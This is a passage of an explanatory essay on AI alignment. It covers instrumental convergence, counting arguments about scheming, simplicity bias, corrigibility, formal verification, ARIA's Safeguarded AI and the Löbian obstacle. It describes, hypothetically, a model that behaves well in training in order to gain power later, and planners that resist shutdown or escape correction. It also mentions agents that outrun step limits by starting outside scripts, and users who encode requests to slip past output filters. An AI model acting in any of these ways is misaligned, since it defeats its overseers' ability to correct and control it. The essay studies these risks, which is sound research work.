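where $P_A(W)$ is the probability that $A$ leads to world $W$. An act with a certain result gets the full $\sigma$, and an act that amounts to a coin toss between two worlds gets about $0.71\sigma$. A wider spread makes an act more likely to come out best (and more likely to come out worst), so Sia leans towards acts that leave less to chance. The lean can be slight. In one of Gallow's illustrations with three acts, the probabilities are 38%, 33% and 29%.

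He found two more tendencies in choices that unfold over time. Sia tends to keep her present desires, because keeping them often lets her choose the better of two results later, whereas changing them would fix the result in advance. She also tends to prefer acts that leave her more choices later. If she can either take today's prize and end the game or wait for later prizes, she will very probably wait, because she would take today's prize only if she preferred it to all the later ones.

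That tendency is consistent with the two-doors example, but Gallow denies that it is a drive to survive. Suppose Sia can take a safe option that ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death and face the same choice again if she lives. Playing opens up more later choices, so random desires will often favour it. Gallow also finds no general tendency to gather resources or improve her own mind, and concludes that the three tendencies at best weakly support the prediction of catastrophe.

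The one-off choices Gallow considered are a poor test of instrumental convergence, because the thesis is about getting into a better position to act later. He did find a preference for keeping options open when he considered choices made over time, which are a better test. How often that preference would lead to seizing resources or resisting people depends on the situations a real system would face, and Gallow did not assign probabilities to those situations.

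Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, dispute even the idea that agents tend to keep their goals. They argue that instrumental rationality does not require this, because an agent that drops a goal is not neglecting the means to any goal it still has. Their argument is about what rationality requires, and a planner like the greenhouse program would still reject the change to its goal.

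Gallow assumed that an AI's desires would be random only for the sake of argument. He thought it fair to object that an AI trained for a task is more likely to want to do that task than to want any of the countless alternatives.

### Counting the goals that fit the training

Counting arguments are meant to close this gap. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) describes their general form: we are drawing from a space with many more Xs than Ys, so without a strong reason to expect a Y, we will probably get an X. The best-known example is in Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* (2023). Carlsmith defines a schemer as a system that behaves well in training as part of a plan to gain power later.

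In Carlsmith's strict version, a system that isn't scheming needs fairly specific goals to earn high reward, while a schemer can have almost any long-term goal, because behaving well for now serves nearly all of them. More schemers than non-schemers would therefore score highly, so other things equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer. Carlsmith gave more credence to a version he called hazy, in which there seem to be many ways for a high-scoring system to end up scheming, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless someone can explain why training would avoid it.

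Belrose and Pope (2024) replied in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks never learn anything general. There are far more ways to memorize the training examples than to generalize from them, because a network that memorizes can do anything on new inputs, while one that generalizes has to give the right answers. By that reasoning, we should expect training to produce networks that memorize.

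They did this calculation for a network that learned to add pairs of numbers of up to four digits. There are 100 million such pairs and 19,999 possible sums, which gives $19{,}999^{100{,}000{,}000}$ ways of assigning a sum to every pair. The training set had only 992 problems. Real networks generalize on this task, even though only a tiny share of the assignments that get those 992 right also get more than half of the other problems right. That share is so small that standard high-precision software rounds it to zero.

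Networks can also represent the bad solutions. Belrose and Pope cite work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who trained networks to do well on the training examples and badly on others. These networks got nearly all the training examples right but scored below 53% on new ones, where guessing would score 50%. Ordinary training from the same region of weights reached 98.5% on new examples, so gradient descent avoided bad solutions that were close by.

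Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, the rule that we should give possibilities equal probability when we have no reason to favour any of them. The rule gives different answers depending on how we divide up the possibilities. If we divide a die's outcomes by face, each of the six gets a probability of one sixth. But if we spread the probability evenly over every angle at which the die could come to rest, we would expect it to balance on a corner fairly often.

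### Counting programs instead of functions

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, answered that the addition example should count programs rather than the functions they compute, where a function is a complete table of inputs and outputs. A vast number of programs can compute the same function, and simple functions have the most.

Suppose every program is 100 bits long, and the computer ignores any bits it doesn't need. A rule that continues a straight line takes 20 bits. The other 80 can be anything, so $2^{80}$ programs compute that line. A program that memorizes the data points needs 60 bits to store them and 40 to set its outputs elsewhere, so there are $2^{40}$ such programs for a given set of points. Programs that compute the line outnumber these memorizers by a factor of $2^{40}$, or about a trillion. If we count this way, we would expect networks to generalize, so the parody no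 longer refutes every counting argument.

It is less clear whether the argument for scheming survives. Suppose all the systems under comparison share the same planning machinery. A helpful one needs $h$ further bits to specify the right goal. A schemer needs $s$ further bits to specify a tendency to work out that good behaviour serves its goal for now, and the remaining bits can then encode any goal. Schemers therefore outnumber helpful systems by $2^{h-s}$ to one. If the right goal takes 50 bits and the scheming takes 30, there are about a million schemers for each helpful system. Swapping the two numbers reverses the ratio. Nobody knows either number for a real network. Hubinger accepted that the counting can properly be done over the actual weights of neural networks, but said that researchers don't understand the weights well enough to do it effectively.

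A commenter on the essay asked what the counting adds once the possibilities are weighted by simplicity. If a coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 tosses, nearly all possible guesses about its chance of heads are wrong, but the true chance is very probably close to 0.6. Another commenter noted that scheming takes extra computation, because the system has to keep track of both the truth and its cover story. If training favours fast computation as well as short descriptions, it is less likely to produce schemers.

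Belrose and Pope also reject the idea that a planner keeps its goal in a separate place. They imagine a hospital program in which a language model proposes many plans for an operation, a second network estimates how likely each is to end in a malpractice suit, and the program picks the plan with the lowest score. With enough proposals, they expect the program to find plans that fool the second network, such as having staff clean the operating room forever instead of operating. They do not expect it to start blackmailing administrators to prevent lawsuits. They may well be right about scheming, but a plan that never leads to an operation is still not what the hospital wanted. Their estimate that scheming has perhaps a 0.1% chance of arising spontaneously, even if correct, therefore does not measure how often systems will have the wrong goals.

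### What experiments show about simple functions

Experiments on small networks give independent evidence that training favours simple functions. This is an example of an inductive bias, a tendency towards some solutions over others that fit the data equally well.

Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, studied networks with seven inputs, each 0 or 1, and one output, also 0 or 1. Seven such inputs have $2^7 = 128$ combinations, so there are $2^{128}$ possible functions, or about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$. The team filled in the weights at random and recorded which function each network computed. If every function had been equally likely, even ten billion random networks would almost certainly never have computed the same one twice. In fact some functions came up again and again, and these were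 mostly ones with short descriptions. Their theoretical argument gives an approximate upper limit on how often a function $f$ appears:

$$P(f) \lesssim 2^{-(aK(f)+b)}$$

Here $K(f)$ is an estimate of the length of the shortest description of $f$, and $a$ and $b$ are constants that don't depend on $f$. Complicated functions must be rare under this limit, but a simple one can be rare too.

*Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard et al., 2025) compared the functions that networks learned in training with a prediction based on how often random weights produce each function and how well that function fits the data. The prediction matched what gradient descent found quite accurately. Changing the spread of the starting weights could weaken the networks' bias towards simplicity, and networks with a weaker bias generalized worse when the function they had to learn was simple.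 The number of functions grows exponentially with complexity, and in the networks that generalized well, the bias was strong enough to cancel that growth.

These results support Hubinger's way of counting over counting functions, at least for small networks. They also support Belrose and Pope's point that the number of bad solutions does not predict what training will find. It is unclear how far the results apply to a network with billions of weights that is trained on text and then with reinforcement learning.

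### Why simplicity does not pick out the right goal

A bias towards simple functions helps developers only if the goal they intend is simpler for the network than the other goals that fit the training. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco and colleagues trained a network to collect a coin in a video game. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. The network learned to go right, and kept going right when the researchers moved the coin. "Go right" fitted the training perfectly and was presumably easier to learn than "get the coin".

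Placing the coin at random in a couple of percent of the training levels was enough to fix this. A commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay took this as evidence against the more pessimistic counting arguments, because the network learned the intended rule even though countless strange ones would also have fitted the new levels. The result does show that a small amount of well-chosen data can make the right goal the simplest one that fits. But the researchers had to know what was ambiguous before they could choose the data.

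How simple something is also depends on the language used to describe it. In a network trained on a lot of human writing, "do what the user meant" may be a short instruction, because the network already has the concepts it needs. "Do whatever gets a high score" may be just as short. The two instructions lead to the same behavior wherever the scoring is accurate, and a complexity measure for functions of seven inputs can't show which is simpler inside a language model.

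Belrose and Pope think neural networks' known biases point away from scheming. Networks are biased towards functions whose output changes little when the input changes slightly, while a schemer has to change its behaviour abruptly when it notices a subtle sign that it could get away with misbehaving. This is a reason to expect such abrupt changes less often, but it doesn't rule them out, because Betley and colleagues produced a model, described earlier, that misbehaved only when a trigger appeared in the message.

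The cases that matter most to MIRI are the hardest to cover with extra data. In its essay on why advanced AI would be lethal by default, MIRI points out that developers can't train a system by letting it try to kill its operators and then marking the attempt as wrong. They have to train it in situations where failure is survivable and hope that what it learns carries over to situations where failure is not. The researchers in the coin experiment had no such restriction, because they could move the coin wherever they liked.

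### How large the target is

How worrying this is depends on how close to the right goal a system has to get. In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Yudkowsky argued that a system could capture nearly all of human values and still produce a worthless future. In his example, a powerful mind that shared every human value except the dislike of repetition might find one excellent experience and replay it forever. If values are this fragile, very few goals are close enough to the right one, and a small error can do as much damage as a large one.

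Yudkowsky doesn't think developers need to hit that target on their first attempt. In the MIRI essay he says he would accept a system that carried out one sufficiently important engineering task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He also thinks a textbook from a hundred years in the future might let people build an aligned superintelligence in six months. He is pessimistic about developers finding working methods in time, without the chance to learn from a fatal mistake.

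In *Corrigibility* (2017), Paul Christiano proposed a larger target, any system that helps its operators stay informed, keeps them in control and lets them fix its mistakes. He argued that such systems lie in "a broad basin of attraction", meaning that a system that starts close enough to this behavior will move closer to it, as a ball released anywhere inside a bowl rolls to the bottom. A household assistant might underestimate how much its owners care about privacy. If its goals include letting them correct it, it will tell them what it has recorded, they will object, and it will improve. An assistant with a fixed and equally mistaken goal might hide the recordings.

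The difference becomes large over many rounds of correction, or over many generations of systems that help build their successors. Ten rounds reduce an error to about a thousandth of its original size if each round halves it, but leave it about 2.6 times as large if each round increases it by a tenth. Christiano claims that the error would shrink in a reasonably corrigible system, so developers would not have to start with a perfect specification of what people value.

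Yudkowsky replied that willingness to be corrected conflicts with how a capable planner reasons. Almost any goal gives it a reason to avoid being switched off, because it can't pursue the goal after that. MIRI researchers had looked for a goal that would make an agent accept shutdown without also giving it a reason to cause or prevent the shutdown, but they had not found a satisfactory one. Yudkowsky also expected a system that learned to defer while it was weak to stop deferring once it became much more capable, because its new options would be unlike anything in its training.

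The failed search is strong evidence about planners with a fixed goal and a shutdown button added afterwards. It is weaker evidence against Christiano's proposal, in which the system would accept shutdown because it wanted to do what its operators preferred. The objection about new capabilities applies to both designs. Even if a system that accepts correction tends to stay that way, this helps only if it starts out close enough to accepting correction and nothing later pushes it too far away. No experiment on present systems can show how a far more capable one would respond to its first real chance to escape correction.

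Yudkowsky has also suggested that corrigibility may have a fairly simple core, in which an agent reasons as if it were unfinished and its programmers could see flaws that it could not. If such a core exists, a bias towards simple functions might help training find it. Nobody has yet written the core down precisely enough to check.

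## Designs that can be proved to behave as intended

Even if someone wrote down precisely how an AI system should behave, developers would still have to check whether a particular system behaves that way on every input, including rare ones that tests miss. Formal verification, a branch of computer science, tries to do this by mathematical proof. A theorem from the 1950s rules out a method that works for every program, but developers can still design a program to make such a proof easier.

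### Why no checker works on every program

Rice's theorem applies to yes-or-no questions about what a program computes, such as whether it ever outputs the letter X. If the answer is yes for some programs and no for others, no procedure can answer correctly for every program. The theorem does not apply to questions about a program's text, such as how long it is.

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, applied the theorem to AI, and later published a longer version, *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025). They assume that someone has already written a judge function $J(i, o)$, which returns 1 if the output $o$ is acceptable for the input $i$ and 0 if it is not. The judge has to be non-trivial, so it rejects at least one output, and for every input it accepts at least one. A model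 $M$ counts as aligned if

$$J(i, M(i)) = 1 \quad \text{for every input } i$$

Now suppose a verifier $V$ could read the code of any model and always say correctly whether it is aligned. Someone could then write a greenhouse program that works as follows:

1. It makes a copy of its own code, which any program can do.
2. It runs $V$ on the copy.
3. If the verdict is "aligned", it opens the vents on a frosty night, which the judge rejects.
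4. If the verdict is "misaligned", it gives only outputs that the judge accepts.

Both verdicts would be wrong, so $V$ cannot exist.

The formal proof relies on the halting problem, the question of whether a given program ever stops. For any program $Q$ and input $x$, one can build a new program that runs $Q$ on $x$ and then gives an acceptable output. If $Q$ never stops, the new program never gives an output, which counts as a failure. Deciding whether the new program behaves acceptably would therefore also decide whether $Q$ stops on $x$, and Alan Turing proved that no procedure can do this for every program.

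None of this rules out proving that a particular program is aligned, or building a verifier that sometimes returns "don't know". Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, argues that no algorithm can certify the safety of highly expressive systems infallibly, completely and tractably at once. A developer can give up completeness and refuse to run any program that the verifier can't certify as safe. This will exclude some safe programs, but the developer may not need them.

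An obvious objection is that real computers have finite memory. A computer with $m$ bits of memory has only $2^m$ states, so in principle a bigger computer could follow it through all of them. Melo and colleagues accept this, but point out that the bigger computer would need an even bigger one to check it, and so on. Gumbau Mezquita claims that a similar barrier remains for any single method meant to cover all finite hardware.

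### Building from parts that have the property

The constructive half of the argument starts with a few parts that provably have some property, and a few ways of combining them that preserve it. Anything built from those parts in those ways also has the property.

For example, a greenhouse heater might accept a power setting between 0 and 1, and break if it receives anything else. The parts are sensor readings between 0 and 1. The permitted operations are multiplying two numbers, averaging them, and subtracting one from 1. Each gives a result between 0 and 1 when its inputs are in that range. Addition is forbidden because it can give a result outside the range, such as 0.8 + 0.7 = 1.5. An engineer could write infinitely many formulas with these parts and operations, and all of them would be safe for the heater, so nobody has to check them individually.

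Melo and colleagues use the same reasoning to argue that a neural network always finishes its calculation. Each layer does a fixed number of multiplications, additions and other simple steps, so a network with a finite number of layers does too.

They conclude that developers should make alignment a property of the architecture from the start instead of trying to establish it for a finished system. This agrees with MIRI's advice to steer early. The theorem gives it some support, but only for properties that are preserved when parts are combined, and alignment may not be one of them. For example, a program that lists every file on a computer is harmless, and so is a program that deletes whatever is on a list its owner has approved. But an owner who feeds the first program's output into the second and approves the list without reading it loses every file. Nobody has produced a set of parts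 and operations that preserves the property of doing what users intend.

### Checking every input or filtering every output

If a network takes inputs of exactly $L$ bits and always finishes, there is a simple way to decide whether it satisfies the judge. A computer can run it on all $2^L$ inputs and apply the judge to each output. At a billion checks a second, the times are as follows:

| Bits of input | Number of inputs | Time to check them all |
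|---|---|---|
| 16 | 65,536 | Less than a thousandth of a second |
| 64 | About $1.8 \times 10^{19}$ | About 585 years |
| 1,000 | About $10^{301}$ | About $3 \times 10^{284}$ years |

A thousand bits holds about 125 characters of plain text, less than many people type into a chatbot. A checker could take a shortcut, because many networks divide their possible inputs into regions within which the output changes in a straight line with the input. It could then check a whole region at once. Melo and colleagues suggest this as a more tractable approach, although a large network can have an enormous number of regions.

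They also suggest leaving the network unchecked and filtering its outputs. The judge examines each output before anyone sees it, and the system replaces any output the judge rejects with a dummy output that the judge is known to accept, such as a refusal. As long as the network and the judge both always finish running, the system satisfies the judge on every input, whatever the network produces. The filter takes extra computing time, and a system that often returns the dummy output is less useful.

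Some developers already use classifiers to detect and block harmful outputs from language models. These classifiers do the same job as the filter, but they are trained networks, so the guarantee covers only what the classifier accepts, which may differ from what people would accept.

The filter also doesn't ensure that the judge is good. Melo and colleagues point out that the same construction could make a system provably misaligned, since an owner could just install a different judge. A user may also get around a good judge by encoding a forbidden request, having the model answer in the same code, and decoding the answer, because a judge that can't read the code will pass every output.

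### Loops and step limits

The guarantee fails for agents because they run in loops. A language model may never produce the marker that ends a reply, so developers cap the length of each reply. But an agent program keeps calling the model until the model's output indicates that the job is finished. Although the cap ends every call, the loop may run forever. A judge that waits for the agent's final output might never receive it, so the question of alignment becomes undecidable again.

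Applying the judge to each command doesn't fully solve the problem, because each £10 payment may be acceptable even though a thousand of them in a row would empty the account.

The remedy is a counter that stops the agent after a fixed number of steps. The agent then always halts, so in principle a computer could go through everything it might do. That would still take an impractical amount of computation. If an agent receives 16 bits of information at each step and runs for only ten steps, there are $65{,}536^{10}$ possible histories, or about $1.5 \times 10^{48}$.

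Melo and colleagues also describe a softer version of the limit, in which the system's own goal makes it want to stop:

$$U(t, s) = R(s) - C(t)$$

Here $R(s)$ is the reward for reaching state $s$, and $C(t)$ is a penalty that grows with the running time $t$ until it exceeds any possible reward. The counter seems much safer because it works whatever the system's goal is. The penalty works only if training has given the system this goal, and the proof was supposed to establish whether training gives systems the intended goal. But the counter limits only the program whose steps it counts, so an agent could start a script on another machine before its steps run out, and the script would keep running.

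Melo and colleagues say that a system that always halts is not necessarily aligned. Halting makes it decidable whether the system is aligned, but the answer may be no, or may take too much computation to find. They suggest keeping the number of steps nearer to $2^{80}$ than to $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$, but even $2^{80}$ steps would take 38 million years on a computer that runs a billion steps a second (a billion such computers would need two weeks). The method also depends on the judge, which they assume and don't construct, and they call writing it the main practical difficulty.

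### Proofs for systems that keep running

A step limit is one way to deal with a loop, but engineers also prove things about controllers meant to run forever. Suppose a greenhouse starts at 5 degrees and loses at most 1 degree a minute, and its heater adds 2 degrees a minute when on. The controller reads the temperature at the start of each minute and runs the heater for that minute if the reading is below 3 degrees. Could the greenhouse ever freeze?

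It can't, because the temperature at the start of a minute never falls below 2 degrees:

- If the reading is 3 or more, the heater stays off and the greenhouse loses at most 1 degree, so the next reading is at least 2.
- If the reading is between 2 and 3, the heater comes on and the temperature rises by at least 1 degree, so the next reading is at least 3.

These two cases cover every temperature the greenhouse can reach and every minute from now on, without anyone having to list the possible histories. But someone has to find the right fact to prove (here, that the reading stays at 2 or above), and this may be very hard for a complicated system.

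The example has the three parts that *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) says a safe AI system should have. The world model is a mathematical description of how the system affects its surroundings, like the figures for heat loss and heating. The specification defines which effects are acceptable, such as never freezing. The verifier produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

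Their definition does not always demand certainty. The guarantee can also be an upper limit on the probability of harm. If $\mathcal{W}$ is the set of world models that people consider possible, the verifier might show that

$$P_W(\text{harm}) \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } W \in \mathcal{W}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a level of risk that society has agreed to accept, ideally after collective deliberation. Where even this is too hard, the definition allows an estimate of the limit that becomes accurate as the computer spends more time on it. The world model should err on the side of caution, for instance by assuming a higher heat loss than anyone expects.

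Dalrymple and colleagues argue that tests alone can't justify enough confidence in dangerous systems. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT over several months, but users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. A car that has driven a million miles without trouble probably fails less than once in a million miles. That estimate holds only while conditions stay the same, and other drivers may behave more aggressively once they are used to the car. Dalrymple and colleagues also compare AI with bridge-building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and a better theory of structures helped bring the rate below 0.4% per decade.

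In *Provably safe systems* (2023), Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro go further and call this approach the only path that guarantees safe, controlled AGI. They argue that people could require a proof even from an AI that nobody understands, because no system, however intelligent, can prove something false. The AI would propose an action and a proof that the action is safe, and a small, simple program would check the proof. If this worked, developers would need to understand the world model, the specification and the checker, but would not need the deep understanding of the AI's reasoning that MIRI asked for in 2017.

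One proposed application is a DNA synthesis machine, which builds DNA to order. In rough outline, a narrow version would have a specification that lists dangerous sequences and forbids the machine to produce any of them. The world model describes how the controller's commands turn into molecules. The proof shows that no order, however a customer phrases it, can lead the controller to build a listed sequence. An AI could design the orders or even the controller, and nobody would have to trust the AI. The proof would not cover a dangerous sequence that is missing from the list, or a customer who orders harmless-looking fragments and joins them at home.

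In a talk, *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes another way to use proofs. His group trained a network to add numbers, used an automated method to turn what it had learned into Python, and then proved in Dafny, a verification language, that the code adds any numbers correctly, including those outside the training set. He called it a toy example. Most of the things people want from an AI lack the exact, agreed specification that addition has.

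### What Safeguarded AI has changed since 2025

The largest public attempt to put these ideas into practice is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme run by the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). It began in mid-2024 under Dalrymple, who goes by "davidad". ARIA originally wanted to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would use world models and proofs to reduce the risks of other AI agents, and to deploy it in areas such as energy networks and clinical trials.

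The programme has since dropped its plan to fund a dedicated machine-learning team. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that commercial models were improving faster than he had expected, and he thought they would soon have many of the necessary abilities anyway. The £18 million set aside for the team went to tools for writing and checking proofs.

ARIA then cancelled a second round of funding for applications that control physical systems and moved its main effort to cybersecurity. It had hoped to demonstrate a way of deploying AI that was far less risky than an open chat interface. But according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, rapid progress had disproved its hypothesis that high-risk AI might not be made openly available. Dalrymple became a technical adviser, and Nora Ammann took over as director. Ammann wrote in the revised thesis, *Safeguarded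 AI* (May 2026), that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, so the programme would try to make society more resilient instead.

This is a much more modest aim than the original one. A verified firewall, which Dalrymple named as his leading idea for a demonstration, would protect a power station from attacks, including attacks by AI, but it would not make the attacking AI aligned.

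The programme's reported results so far are mostly theory, models and tools. ARIA's *Funded projects* describes teams that are defining languages for world models, specifications and proofs, and that aim to produce a dissertation-length definition. The start-up HASH interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, modelled their work mathematically, and identified uses for the approach. By late 2026 ARIA was inviting teams to build security software with machine-checked proofs in eight-week stages, with a separate team trying to break each system. ARIA had not yet announced the winners of an earlier call. The programme is due to end in 2027.

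### How large a system people have verified

The best evidence that verification works on real systems predates the programme. HACMS, a project of the US defence research agency DARPA, put formally verified components into real vehicles, including a helicopter that carries people. According to Ammann, the components withstood sustained attack by expert testers. One was seL4, a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls what every other program may do.

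The kernel has fewer than 10,000 lines of code, and people wrote them with the proof in mind. Ammann acknowledges that the effort of proving has historically scaled poorly with system size. Similarly, chip designers often verify smaller parts of a design formally and rely on randomised testing for the whole.

A neural network's weights are not chosen to make proofs about its behavior easy. The ARIA thesis proposes to prove that neural controllers behave as intended by using certificates, mathematical objects that are hard to find but fairly easy to check. For a network that controls a power grid, a second network could learn the certificate, and a small trusted program would check it. This might well work for a controller with a clear physical task, such as never letting a greenhouse fall below 2 degrees. It is much less obvious what the certificate for a general assistant would be, because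 someone would first have to say what the assistant must never do.

### Whether a proof can cover the world

Andrew Dickson made the most detailed case against relying on this approach in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). He objects that proofs apply to symbols, while people care about what happens in the world. If a storm breaks a pane and the greenhouse starts losing 4 degrees a minute, the seedlings will freeze even though the proof about the heater is still valid, because the proof was based on slower heat loss.

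Dickson uses the Mars rover Perseverance as an example. Engineers used a verification tool to rule out certain faults in the software that helped it land, but they proved nothing about the atmosphere, the parachute or a defective transistor. By the estimates he cites, about half of all Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for about 20% of the risk. Perfect software would therefore lower the failure rate only from about 50% to 40%.

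Modelling gets harder when the danger involves living things. Dickson argues that to predict exactly what a new virus would do to a person, you would have to simulate the virus and the whole body for years. In 2022 researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell, and a human body has around 36 trillion cells. Simulating a whole body would also require detailed measurements of it. When scientists at Google mapped about a millionth of a human brain, the data took up 1.4 petabytes.

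A commenter on the essay replied that the proposals never needed such a simulation, because they involve narrower questions, such as whether a machine can produce certain known pathogens. This seems right for those questions. A cautious model can also replace an exact one, since the specification can forbid a sequence when nobody knows whether it is dangerous.

But more cautious assumptions can require better equipment or make a system less useful. If the owner assumes that the greenhouse could lose up to 4 degrees a minute, the owner can no longer guarantee anything with the same heater and has to buy a bigger one. A DNA machine that rejects every unfamiliar sequence is safe but almost useless to a laboratory that studies new proteins. Nobody has measured how large this alignment tax would be for a general-purpose AI. It would depend on how many useful actions a cautious model would rule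 out.

*On Controllability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) quotes a more radical doubt from Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher. He argued that a proof based on current physics might become irrelevant when physicists revise their theories. This worries me less than ordinary mistakes about an AI's surroundings, which are far more common.

Specifying harm is a separate problem from modelling the world. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that neither "harm" nor "cause" is easy to define formally, though philosophers and computer scientists have proposed definitions. They suggest defining harm separately for each setting, or using several specifications at once so that a mistake in one matters less. The ARIA thesis mentions a limit on how much the system may raise the probability of a bad outcome, compared with doing nothing. These proposals are far from covering a chatbot, as Dickson's example of misinformation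 shows. A genuine photograph can mislead people when someone posts it out of context, so a specification that checked only whether each statement was true would not catch it.

Dickson and the proponents also disagree about what counts as a guarantee. He thinks they promise failure rates of effectively zero, and says that showing a 1% chance of producing a pathogen would be much less interesting than proving it can't happen. This is a fair reading of Tegmark and Omohundro's boldest claims, but it fits Dalrymple and colleagues less well, because their definition accepts an upper limit on the probability of failure. A limit of one in a billion would be extremely valuable if people could trust the model behind it. Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, also supports verification research as one approach among several, but thinks that many papers substantially over-claim.

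A correct proof guarantees a machine's behaviour only if the machine matches the one described in the proof. Someone who buys a DNA synthesiser can't easily confirm that its circuits match, and someone who uses a chatbot over the internet can't see the system at all. Dickson expects that such guarantees would require continuous physical inspections. Ammann lists this difficulty among the programme's open problems and hopes that methods from cryptography and secure hardware can help. If a system rewrites its own code, a proof about the old version also may not carry over to the new one, a problem connected with a result called Löb's theorem.

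### What AI-written proofs would change

Verification takes a lot of work, and proponents' main answer is that AI will do it. Dalrymple argues that proofs are an unusually good task to give an AI that nobody fully trusts. An AI writing ordinary code can pass the tests without solving the problem, but cheating on a proof is much harder because it has to cover every case and a small trusted program checks it. Investors have also begun to take an interest. Dina (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Series A lead investor, Jaan Tallinn, backs Sequent* that a London start-up had raised $2.2 million for an AI tool that searches for proofs that software obeys its safety rules.

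Dickson accepted in 2024 that AI would probably help with proofs, but he doubted that it would help much with models and specifications before superintelligence arrived, which would be too late. The progress that led ARIA to cancel its machine-learning team supports his forecast about proofs. It also makes his forecast about models and specifications less certain, since systems that can do long engineering tasks may be able to draft models too, though someone would still have to decide whether the drafts were right.

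Ammann expects the same shift. She writes that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust will depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to examine carefully. Her team is funding tools that look for hidden assumptions and show people surprising cases that a specification would allow. She adds that how much AI can help still depends on how aligned and reliable it is. A proof checker would accept a valid proof that a firewall blocks every address on a list even if the list were empty, so someone still has to check the list.

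## Designs built on new foundations instead of trained networks

A trained network is hard to verify partly because gradient descent sets its weights without producing an explanation of how they work. MIRI hoped to avoid this problem by finding another way to build capable systems, so that the builders would understand each part from the start.

In the *2018 Update*, Soares warned that gradient descent could reach general intelligence the way evolution did, without any model of what it was doing, and with a similar result. Evolution selected for reproduction, but people now use birth control because the brains it produced pursue things that only tended to go along with reproduction.

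### The Agent Foundations agenda

MIRI published its first technical agenda in 2014 and later renamed it Agent Foundations. *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014) lists supporting papers on six problems, including how an agent should make decisions, how it should reason about mathematical facts it has not yet worked out, and how it could learn what people value. The agenda itself, Soares and Fallenstein's *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, groups most of these problems under "highly reliable agent designs".

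Much of the difficulty comes from the way textbooks describe agents. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) explains that the usual theory treats an agent as separate from its environment, able to model that environment in every detail, and with no need to think about itself. But a real AI runs on a computer that is part of the world it has to model. The AI is much smaller than that world, and it may be able to edit its own program.

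MIRI's aim in studying these problems was what Soares called "deconfusion", being able to think about a subject without accidentally talking nonsense. It did not expect the answers to serve as blueprints. Soares gave the example of asking what happens when you subtract infinity from both sides of "infinity plus 8 equals infinity". The best mathematicians of 1700 had no good answer, but a student today can learn one because later mathematicians worked out better concepts.

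### Why a program can't simply trust its successor

One problem on the agenda was how an AI could safely replace itself with a better version. MIRI studied it in systems that act only on mathematical proof, because the question can be stated exactly for such systems.

Suppose a greenhouse program, A, takes an action only after finding a proof that the action won't freeze the seedlings. It looks for proofs in a formal system $T$, a fixed set of axioms and rules strong enough for ordinary arithmetic. An engineer offers A an upgrade, B, which finds proofs faster but follows the same rule and uses the same $T$. Installing B is itself an action, so A needs a proof that it is safe. By reading B's code, A can prove this:

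*If B takes an action, then $T$ contains a proof that the action is safe.*

But A needs to prove this:

*If B takes an action, then the action is safe.*

Write $S$ for "the action is safe" and $\Box S$ for "$T$ contains a proof of $S$". To get from the first statement to the second, A needs $\Box S \to S$, meaning that if $T$ contains a proof of $S$, then $S$ is true. This looks harmless, because anyone who relies on $T$ presumably believes it. But in 1955 the logician Martin Löb proved that

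$$\text{if } T \text{ proves } (\Box S \to S), \text{ then } T \text{ proves } S.$$

So $T$ can prove $\Box S \to S$ only for statements $S$ that it can already prove. If it could prove this for every statement, it would prove every statement, including that it is safe to open the vents on a frosty night.

Löb's argument uses a sentence $L$ that refers to itself: "If $T$ contains a proof of $L$, then $S$." Logicians can construct such a sentence in any system that handles enough arithmetic. The argument also relies on $T$ being able to check its own proofs and chain them together.

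1. Suppose $T$ contains a proof of $L$. Since $L$ means $\Box L \to S$, that is a proof of $\Box L \to S$. $T$ can also check the proof of $L$, which gives it a proof of $\Box L$. Chaining the two gives a proof of $S$. $T$ can carry out this reasoning itself, so $T$ proves $\Box L \to \Box S$.
2. Now suppose $T$ also proves $\Box S \to S$. Together with step 1, this gives $\Box L \to S$.
3. But $\Box L \to S$ is exactly what $L$ means, so $T$ has proved $L$.
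4. $T$ can check that proof, so it proves $\Box L$.
5. From steps 2 and 4, $T$ proves $S$.

MIRI researchers called the resulting difficulty the Löbian obstacle. Patrick LaVictoire explained in MIRI's *New report* (2015) that Löb's theorem matters because it illustrates the self-reference involved when an algorithm treats its own output as part of the universe.

There are simple ways around it, but they lose much of the benefit of the upgrade. A could check each of B's proofs before B acts, but then B could never act on its own. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (Weaver, 2013) describes a similar arrangement in which the second agent may only think and the first does all the acting. Engineers could also give A an extra axiom stating that proofs in $T$ are correct. A could then approve B, but B would lack the extra axiom and could not approve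 a successor as strong as itself. Stacking ten such axioms would give the greenhouse ten upgrades, each reasoning in a weaker system than the one before.

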